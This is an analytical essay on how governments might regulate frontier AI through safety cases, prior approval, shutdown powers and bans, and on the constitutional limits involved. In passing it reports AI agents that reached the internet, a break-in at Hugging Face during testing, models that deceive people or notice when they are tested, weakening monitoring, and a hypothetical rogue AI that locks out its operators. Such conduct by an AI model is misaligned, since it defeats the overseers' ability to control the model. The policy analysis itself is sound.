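| How it tends to fail | Review becomes a formality, or takes too long | The order comes too late or covers too much | The definition catches harmless systems or misses dangerous ones |

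The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a model is safe. Such a model stays off the market under prior approval but usually keeps running under a shutdown power. A ban forbids a system even if its developer can show that it is safe.

### Safety cases

Before a regulator can approve a model, it needs a submission from the developer to assess. In several dangerous industries, companies submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Operators had to explain how they controlled the worst hazards on their own platform, including those a standard checklist might have missed.

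A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each rests on evidence that a reviewer can check. Suppose a developer wants to show that releasing a model won't lead to an attack with a biological weapon. It might argue as follows:

1. The model gives a novice no real help with the hardest steps. In a trial, novices who used it did no better at a harmless equivalent than novices who didn't.
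2. If it could help, its filters would block the request. Hired experts spent weeks trying to get past them and failed.
3. If someone did get past them, the developer would notice and close the account in time.
4. Nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the filters.

The developer needs the other three claims only if claim 1 is false. It then needs all three, because someone who steals the weights can bypass even the best filters.

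*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument that a developer can make for its model's safety: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it would not try, or trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. Inability is the easiest to test, but developers will no longer be able to make that argument as models improve. They will then depend more on controls, and UK AISI found in December that some of the monitoring behind those controls is getting weaker.

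Testing alone can't support a very strong safety claim. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent test runs, the results show with 95% confidence only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 runs in 1,000. In general, *n* clean runs rule out failure rates above roughly 3/*n* at that confidence level. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million runs would therefore take about 3 million clean runs, and customers may run a popular model more often than that in a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

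A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years. A developer writing a safety case for a model it has already decided to sell will be tempted to assume safety too, so the regulator needs staff who can find weak claims and are free to reject them.

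### What aircraft and drug approval can teach

Aviation rules allow a failure that would destroy an airliner no more than about once in a billion flying hours. Nobody could test for that directly, so engineers calculate the rate from how often each part fails and what happens when several fail together. They can do this because they understand how an aeroplane works.

Nobody can predict a new drug's effects on the whole body in this way, so American law makes the manufacturer test it on progressively larger groups of people and compare them with people who didn't take it. The system's most famous success came in 1960 and 1961, when Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide. In countries that had allowed it, thousands of babies were born with severe defects.

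Frontier models are closer to drugs than to aeroplanes, since developers learn what the models do mainly by trying them. But drug trials are good at finding side effects that harm one patient in a hundred, whereas the worst dangers of AI might happen only once. A model, unlike a pill, may also be able to tell that it is being tested. Drugs stay the same for decades, but developers update their models every few weeks, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new review.

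The time needed for review is also a problem. Drug trials take years, and a frontier model may be out of date within a year. If reviews took 18 months, prior approval would amount to a ban on new models.

The aviation system failed when the regulator relied too heavily on the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft better. The plane had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate, because developers know their own systems better.

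Regulators can also be too cautious. An official who approves a deadly product will face angry families and a public inquiry, but one who delays a lifesaving product by two years seldom hears from the people it could have saved, because most of them never learn that it could have helped.

### Federal bills on testing before release

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a bill to create an AI Safety Board. Developers would have had to let the board examine new frontier models 45 days before release. They would also have had to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours in some cases. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked the bill on 29 September 2026, the same day that six companies signed the White House accord.

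Forty-five days is long enough for a useful examination. UK AISI ran its simulated attacks with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release and learned a good deal. But giving an examiner access amounts to prior approval only if the examiner has a standard to apply and the power to refuse. An examination period that starts shortly before release would also come too late for dangers that arise inside the company, such as those from the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

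An older bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would set up a federal testing programme to give Congress the evidence it needs to design federal oversight, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Developers that broke the bill's rules would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill would sensibly have officials learn how to test models before anyone asked them to license one.

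Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler took a much lighter approach in the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams points out that companies would be free to ignore the guidelines.

### The power to order a shutdown

Shutdown orders deal with models that prove dangerous after a regulator has approved them, or where no approval system exists. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers to build a way to shut down their models and to use it when the Department of Homeland Security orders them to in an emergency, such as a loss of control. A cybersecurity agency within the department would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers, Roll Call reports.

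The penalties are up to $2 million a day for having no shutdown mechanism and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The company with $50 billion in annual revenue from the earlier example earns $20 million in about three and a half hours. A year of defiance would cost it $7.3 billion, or nearly 15% of its revenue, far more than it could lose under the state disclosure laws. But a developer whose model earned $60 million a day would still make a profit while ignoring the order, so the state would also need a court that could force it to comply.

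Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a similar requirement in the AI Emergency Button Act. The day before he brought the bill forward, Stanciuc reported that senators of both parties expected no AI bill to advance (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Warner explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Kennedy brought the bill forward on 16 September, and Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and killed it that day (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026).

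Requiring developers to build in a shutdown mechanism is easier to defend than giving the government power to order its use. Factories fit emergency stop buttons to their machines, and few people consider this oppressive. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told Roll Call that no law currently guarantees that a developer could shut down a malfunctioning model.

Klaassen and Frazier consider it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Leaving any of these questions unanswered could make a shutdown law useless or harmful.

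"Switching off a model" could mean closing the public website, cutting off businesses that have built the model into their products, stopping the developer's own staff from using it, halting the training of its successor, or destroying every copy of the weights. Closing the website may be enough if a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but it won't stop an agent that is attacking other computers from inside the company. If the developer has published the weights, an order to the developer won't affect the copies on other people's machines.

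Deciding who can issue an order involves a trade-off between speed and care. A minister can act in an hour but may have political motives, while a court is more independent but will usually want to hear evidence and argument first. The law could let an agency act at once on published grounds, with the order expiring after, say, seven days unless a judge extends it. It could also require the agency to choose the narrowest order that would work.

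A shutdown power depends on monitoring and fast incident reports, because officials can't stop something they don't know about. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had reached the internet. California's 15-day reporting deadline would often be too slow for officials to use such a power effectively.

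Some opponents think a shutdown mechanism is itself dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) imagines a rogue AI that is attacking the power grid and has changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out its operators. A shutdown mechanism that needed those passwords would fail when people needed it most. A foreign hacker might also learn to trigger it, which would be serious once hospitals or banks relied on the model. These risks are good reasons to put a physical switch in the data centre and guard it well, but weaker reasons to have no switch, because a developer without one would face the same rogue model with fewer options.

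### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has already shut down frontier models without any special law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) identifies this as the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

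Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government didn't publish the order. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the order most likely rested on regulations under a 2018 export law. Those regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. They also let the department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the public consultation that new rules normally need.

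The law fits a model's weights fairly well, because they are technology that someone could carry abroad. But ordinary users never receive the weights. They send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back, and export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to some remote access, apparently because members thought existing law didn't cover it.

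The two sides also disagreed about the danger of a method Amazon's researchers had found for getting past Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks said the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic restored both models.

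The episode shows that a government can stop public use of a frontier model within hours if the developer cooperates. This matters because sceptics sometimes doubt that a shutdown order would work at all. It is much weaker evidence that officials would use the power well. The order named no standard that Anthropic could meet to get its models back. It also appeared to contradict the president's own policy. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that he had asked agencies to design a voluntary review scheme only ten days earlier.

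The order was also much broader than its purpose required. If the worry was that foreign attackers might use Fable 5 to find software flaws, the narrowest remedy would have been to restrict that kind of request while Anthropic repaired its filters. CEPA, a Washington research institute, argues that the shutdown hurt the people using the models to defend computer systems. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, notes that all software has vulnerabilities and asks whether the government may now shut down an American model whenever someone reports a vulnerability in it.

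A supporter of the order can fairly answer that officials who fear an attack have to act before they know all the facts, and that a mistaken shutdown of a few weeks is easy to reverse. But these points justify a temporary order with quick review better than an unpublished letter with no end date. Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington wants the power to switch models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure. Amodei had asked for something like this days before the letter arrived, writing that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

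### Florida's request for an injunction

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. An injunction is a court order that requires someone to do something or stop doing it. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that this one would bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep children in Florida off ChatGPT.

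The request is part of a lawsuit that Florida filed in June, which accuses OpenAI of negligence, misleading consumers and creating a public nuisance. Florida had already persuaded a federal judge to send the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

To get a temporary injunction from a Florida judge, the state must normally show that it is likely to win the case, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. Uthmeier relied on the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, including attempted hacks of US government websites. He also cited a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by models. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*,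 add that most of the cases investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm.

Florida's motion cited Altman's call for the industry to slow down and claimed that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI had already paused some training. It could end that pause whenever it liked, but it would need a judge's permission to end an injunction.

OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the entire industry rather than for one company. This objection is convenient but has merit, because an order that bound OpenAI alone would give its rivals months to overtake it, and they might be less careful. The remedy also fits the lawsuit poorly. A judge who found that ChatGPT misled Floridians could easily order the company to stop misleading them, but an order about training models in other states would need a longer legal argument. A county court would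 also have no staff who could judge whether guardrails were good enough.

News coverage up to early December 2026 reported no ruling on the request. The motion asks a judge to supervise the development of frontier AI, which is a sign that worried state officials have few other tools.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the most far-reaching federal bill on 23 September 2026. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill covers any system that does either of the following:

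- exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks;
- is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors had changed the wording since announcing the bill three weeks earlier. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that merely "match" people across "a broad range" of tasks. Some models on sale in 2026 would arguably have met that description.

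Besides banning superintelligence, the bill would pause work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it.

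People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors' summary compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to the summary, companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a common name for ending a company's legal existence.

Supporters of the bill include some employees of the companies it would restrict. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Others who worry about AI think the bill goes too far. Steinhauser's group praised the kill switch bill but wanted "a more measured approach" than Sanders's ban.

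The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs and said the bill would not pause all AI. The disagreement is partly about whether today's models, or specialised ones, could deliver most of those benefits, and partly about how long the pause would last, which the bill doesn't specify. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts in the new department empty, while one who liked it could fill them in a month and issue weak rules.

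### The trouble with defining what to ban

A ban on superintelligence alone would probably apply too late. The only ways to show that a system could overthrow humanity are to trust an indirect test or to let it try, and both require the system to exist already. The Sanders and Casar bill therefore also bans systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include systems' ability to deceive people, modify their own functions, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

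But ordinary models have some of these traits. In their announcement, quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the sponsors stated that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is right, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading developers already use. It would forbid people to develop, possess, fund or deploy them, so it might also apply to a student who had downloaded a capable model to a laptop.

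The penalties make a vague definition riskier because, as Reason notes, they cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Developers can't be sure of a model's abilities before training it, but after the incidents of 2026 every researcher knows that a new model may deceive people. A prosecutor could therefore argue that almost any large training run was reckless.

The sponsors could answer that a developer could keep its model by removing the dangerous capabilities under their new department's supervision. That would make the law less drastic, but researchers can't yet remove capabilities reliably. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Dangerous capabilities can also be hard to separate from useful ones, since a model that is good at ordinary programming will tend to be good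 at programming AI.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the same, is the trait that people who fear superintelligence worry about most. Reason found that the bill uses the term once and never defines it. Lorica's worry about defining the term is justified, because AI can take over research by degrees:

- An engineer asks a model to fix an error in some training software.
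- Models write most of the developer's code, and people choose the experiments.
- Models choose and run the experiments, and people approve the results.
- Models design and train their successors without anyone's approval.

Hardly anyone would ban the first of these, many people would ban the last, and the leading developers are somewhere in between and progressing quickly. Reason cites a November 2026 METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. Lawyers could argue for years about whether that meets the standard of "greatly accelerates".

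A law could forbid any training run unless a qualified person had reviewed and approved its design. That rule would be clear, and inspectors could check compliance. But a tired engineer might approve a plan he didn't understand, and his signature would still count as human control. A limit on how fast models may improve would avoid this weakness, but it would need an agreed measure of capability, which Anthropic and OpenAI have not found.

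The definition could instead follow the model of the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Many ingredients of these weapons have peaceful uses, such as treating water with chlorine, so the treaty covers toxic chemicals and their precursors unless someone holds them for a permitted purpose and in amounts consistent with it. It also lists the most dangerous substances for inspectors to monitor. An AI law could similarly forbid automated AI research above a certain scale outside supervised facilities, while still allowing engineers to use coding assistants. Applying the law would still require judging purpose and scale, but not whether a trait "could lead to" something that nobody has seen.

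A permanent ban and an honestly run licensing system might both block superintelligence for now. If Scher and colleagues are right that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence share human values, no developer could write a convincing safety case for one, and a regulator would refuse every application. The regulator could change its decision if the science improved, while a ban would stay until Congress repealed it. People who trust regulators will see this flexibility as an advantage of licensing, but people who expect the companies to capture the regulators will see it as the main reason for a ban.

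### One imagined model under all three powers

Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere use a proportionality test to decide whether a coercive measure goes too far. The measure must serve a legitimate aim, be suited to that aim, and be no harsher than needed, and its harms must not outweigh its benefits. Saving lives is clearly a legitimate aim, so AI cases depend mostly on the other three requirements.

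A hypothetical AI model speeds up medical research enough to save 20,000 lives a year, but it could also help a terrorist make a virus. Officials put the chance of such an attack at 1 in 1,000 a year and the likely toll at 10 million deaths, or an expected 10,000 deaths a year. Newer models will replace it after two years. If a regulator reviews the model for three months before release and requires filters that cut the danger by 80%, the results over the two years are as follows.

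| | Lives saved by research | Expected deaths from attacks | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 saved |
| Prior approval | 35,000 | 3,500 | 31,500 saved |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Prior approval passes the test. It suits the aim because the filters work, and it prevents more deaths than it causes. But a review lasting more than about ten and a half months would leave people worse off than no law at all. A ban fails the test because it is harsher than necessary, since approval removes most of the danger and keeps most of the benefit.

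Now suppose the regulator has approved the model and someone publishes a way past its filters. The chance of an attack rises to 1 in 100 a year until the developer repairs the filters, which will take a month. Over that month, the expected number of people killed is about 8,300, while the model's research would save about 1,700. A full shutdown order would therefore save about 6,600 lives on balance.

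A narrower order that let only vetted laboratories ask the model about biology might do better. If it removed 90% of the danger and kept 90% of the benefit, its balance would be about 7,300 lives, and the full shutdown would be harsher than needed. But if attackers could easily pose as laboratories and the narrower order removed only half of the danger, its balance would fall to about 4,000, and the full shutdown would be justified. Officials in an emergency may not know which of these is true, which is a reason to begin with the full shutdown and narrow it within days.

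The ban is easier to justify if the danger is extinction. Suppose the same model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping human control and killing everyone, and no known safeguard reduces that chance. The expected loss is 8 million lives, far more than the 40,000 the model would save, and no milder measure works, so a ban on models of this kind passes every part of the test.

But the conclusion depends heavily on that probability. By this reckoning, a ban would be justified at any probability above 1 in 200,000, and nobody can estimate the chance of extinction that precisely. Anyone who guesses the figure faces the problem of Bostrom's mugger again. The exercise supports a ban only for systems whose danger is backed by better evidence than a guess, but it supports approval and narrow shutdown orders on much more modest assumptions. It also leaves out harms that are hard to count in lives, such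 as the loss of developers' constitutional rights or officials' misuse of the new powers.

### The bills after the November elections

Congress had passed none of these bills when Americans voted in November 2026.

| Bill | Main power | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley) | Federal testing programme | Went to a Senate committee, September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Shutdown mechanism and shutdown orders | Introduced in the House, 23 July 2026 |
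| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Voluntary guidelines for AI agents | Introduced in the House, 3 September 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Shutdown mechanism | Paul blocked it, 16 September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Ban, pause and prior approval | Introduced, 23 September 2026 |
| AI Safety Board bill (Warner) | Access before release and incident reports | Cruz blocked it, 29 September 2026 |

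The two blocked bills may have had more support than the outcome suggests. When a sponsor asks the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, one senator can block it without a recorded vote, so there is no count of how many of the other 99 were in favour.

Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said he wanted to start with a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the bill from September.

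## Developers' rights and the danger of misused state power

Even the "skinny bill" that Casar has in mind would face two objections that don't depend on how dangerous AI is. One is that compelling developers violates their rights, and the other is that officials will misuse the power. People often raise both at once, but they need different answers. The rights objection would apply even if every official were wise and honest, just as an honest detective still needs a warrant to search a house. The misuse objection doesn't depend on developers having rights, because officials could turn the same power against the public.

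### Code and model outputs as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and programmers have argued since the 1990s that this covers code. The best-known case, *Bernstein v. United States*, began when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government classed strong encryption as a weapon, so he needed a licence to publish the program online. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The panel's ruling protected source code, which programmers write and read, but did not extend to object code, which only a machine runs. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules in the meantime, and the case ended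 without a binding precedent.

Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train and run a frontier AI model, because engineers read, discuss and teach them, but probably doesn't protect the model's weights, which instruct a machine and mean almost nothing to a human reader. If they are right, a law against publishing a model's weights is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a law against publishing a paper on how to train one.

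A developer could reply that researchers study weights too, and that releasing them makes a political point about openness. In a similar case in 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting it. The order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

A model's outputs are harder to classify. A chatbot has no free-speech rights of its own, but the person who prompts it does, and so do its readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office for communist propaganda from abroad before they could receive it, because it burdened the recipients. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat generated text as an amplified form of the user's speech. The question remains open. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she wasn't yet prepared to hold that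 a chatbot's output was speech. She was hearing a lawsuit over a 14-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with the chatbot.

Much of what worries people about frontier AI isn't speech under any legal theory. An agent that breaks into a company's servers expresses no opinion, so rules on containing hacking tests or guarding model weights raise few First Amendment problems. Disclosure laws may raise more, because the amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A duty to publish test results is easier to defend than a duty to publish the company's views on a disputed risk, because test results are facts about a product.

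### The rule against prior restraint

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts presume it unconstitutional. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused to allow it. Under the test that lawyers take from the case, the government can block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. In 1979 a federal judge thought an article on how a hydrogen bomb works met this test and barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing it. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

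Some people who fear superintelligence want the government to classify dangerous AI research from the moment of discovery, as it does nuclear weapon designs. Mark and Scher consider this the hardest kind of rule to defend. The judge in the *Progressive* case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do because governments had tested several, but nobody could show a court that a paper on training methods leads directly and immediately to a catastrophe.

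Licensing has better prospects. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set conditions for a licence that restricts speech, and Mark and Scher adapt them to AI. The law must state clear standards, the agency must decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must justify any refusal. Courts demand less when a rule applies regardless of what the speaker says, as with a permit for a large gathering in a park. A security inspection for every large model might qualify for this easier test. But if a rule barred models from explaining how to make nerve gas, the government would have to show that the rule served a compelling purpose and restricted no more speech than necessary, because it would target what the model says.

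In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful activities, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher think a rule against helping people make biological weapons would fit that precedent, but that some courts may find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract.

The film-censorship conditions would also weaken prior approval by reversing the burden of proof. If a court decided that releasing a model was speech, the government would have to show that the model was dangerous, and the developer would win doubtful cases. Legislators therefore have a strong reason to write rules about security, containment and testing rather than about what a model may output.

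### Due process and compensation

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking someone's liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. The same duty binds the states. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might have been at fault. In an emergency the hearing can come later. In 1908 the Court let Chicago's health officials seize rotting poultry from a cold store and left the owner to contest the seizure afterwards.

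Mark and Scher infer that a developer would normally get a hearing before it lost a licence, but perhaps not if its model was about to hurt people. They suggest that licences should lapse unless the developer renews them, so that no company acquires a permanent right to run a particular model. A well-drafted law could meet these requirements without much trouble, but officials who act without one are more likely to violate them.

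The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, a requirement that Mark and Scher leave aside. A ban could destroy the value of a model that cost billions of dollars to build, but that alone might not entitle the developer to payment. In 1887 the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol. Courts now consider how much value the owner has lost and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep using the property as before. A developer whose chief executive has asked for regulation will struggle to argue that it did not expect any.

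A government that takes property for itself is in a weaker position. In 2015 the Court required payment for raisins that a federal programme had taken from growers to keep prices up. So a state would probably owe a developer a fair price if it seized the weights and ran the model itself, but probably nothing if it only switched the model off. It could still choose to pay for a shutdown, and there is some case for sharing the cost if the public gains.

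### What agencies may do without Congress

American agencies have only the powers Congress gives them. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance. Two years later it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. It also struck down a federal ban on bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun, because Congress had banned only machine guns.

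According to Mark and Scher, no existing agency has clear authority to license frontier models. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct companies to supply what the country needs for its defence, but it is an awkward basis for restricting a product. They rate the main options as follows.

| Kind of rule | Main legal risk | Mark and Scher's view |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing under a clear act of Congress | Prior restraint | Likely to survive with clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts |
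| Sudden withdrawal of a licence | Due process | Likely to survive if the danger is imminent |
| Licensing by presidential order under existing laws | Lack of authority | Too risky to rely on |
| Secrecy for AI research | Prior restraint | Survives only where the danger is direct, immediate and irreparable |

Scher helped draft the agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, so he has an interest in finding that strong rules are lawful. But the paper cautiously advises legislators to assume that courts will protect AI strongly and to write their laws accordingly.

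Mark and Scher's least cautious proposal is that Congress exempt AI rules from the usual review and public comment, so that regulators can keep up with the models. An important federal rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open to public comment and up to 90 more days in a final review. These steps can take about eight months, not counting the time officials need to write the rule. But the exemption would also remove the stages at which outsiders can point out a mistake or a favour to a particular company.

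### The European approach

In the United States, the outcome of a case can depend on how a judge classifies the rule, for example as a restriction on speech or on conduct. European courts give this classification less weight. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression, property and the freedom to conduct a business, but lets legislators limit any of these rights if the limit passes the proportionality test.

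In 2002 an EU court applied that test when Pfizer challenged a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic it made that farmers put in animal feed. Scientists disagreed about whether this use would make human infections harder to treat. The court upheld the ban, ruling that the EU could act before anyone had proved the danger, but not on the basis of a purely hypothetical risk.

A European court reviewing an AI law would therefore spend more time on the evidence and on whether a milder rule would work. Neither side could win just by applying a label, such as developers calling their weights speech or a government calling a useless rule content-neutral. But European judges give legislators a lot of freedom on complex technical questions, so a developer with a reasonable case may still lose.

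### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most important American case on the misuse of state power over a frontier developer concerned two conditions that Anthropic had attached to military use of its model, Claude, rather than a safety law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do. The department gave the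 company a top-secret clearance while the limits were in force.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The department said that it would obey the law and that no supplier should have a veto over military operations.

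On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even outside defence. Formal designations followed in early March.

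The 2010 law that the California court examined defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. A buyer who finds a supplier's terms unacceptable usually buys from someone else. Notice & Comment points out that the department bypassed ordinary procurement channels and also used a second rarely invoked statute, from 2018. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington.

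In California, a judge suspended the measures in March while the case continued, Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. In its only written justification, a four-page memorandum, the government warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to models it had already delivered. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's formal decision, one of his officials had emailed Amodei about a new contract and said the two sides were "very close".

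Lin concluded that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and stretched the 2010 law beyond its meaning. She said the department was free to choose another supplier, but had wronged the company by punishing it well beyond the loss of its contract.

In April the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Clearinghouse's summary of the case quotes the majority's finding that Hegseth "did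 not transgress any limits on his authority". The majority considered it Hegseth's job to balance the risks of a new technology.

Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning, although Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure how it applies to them.

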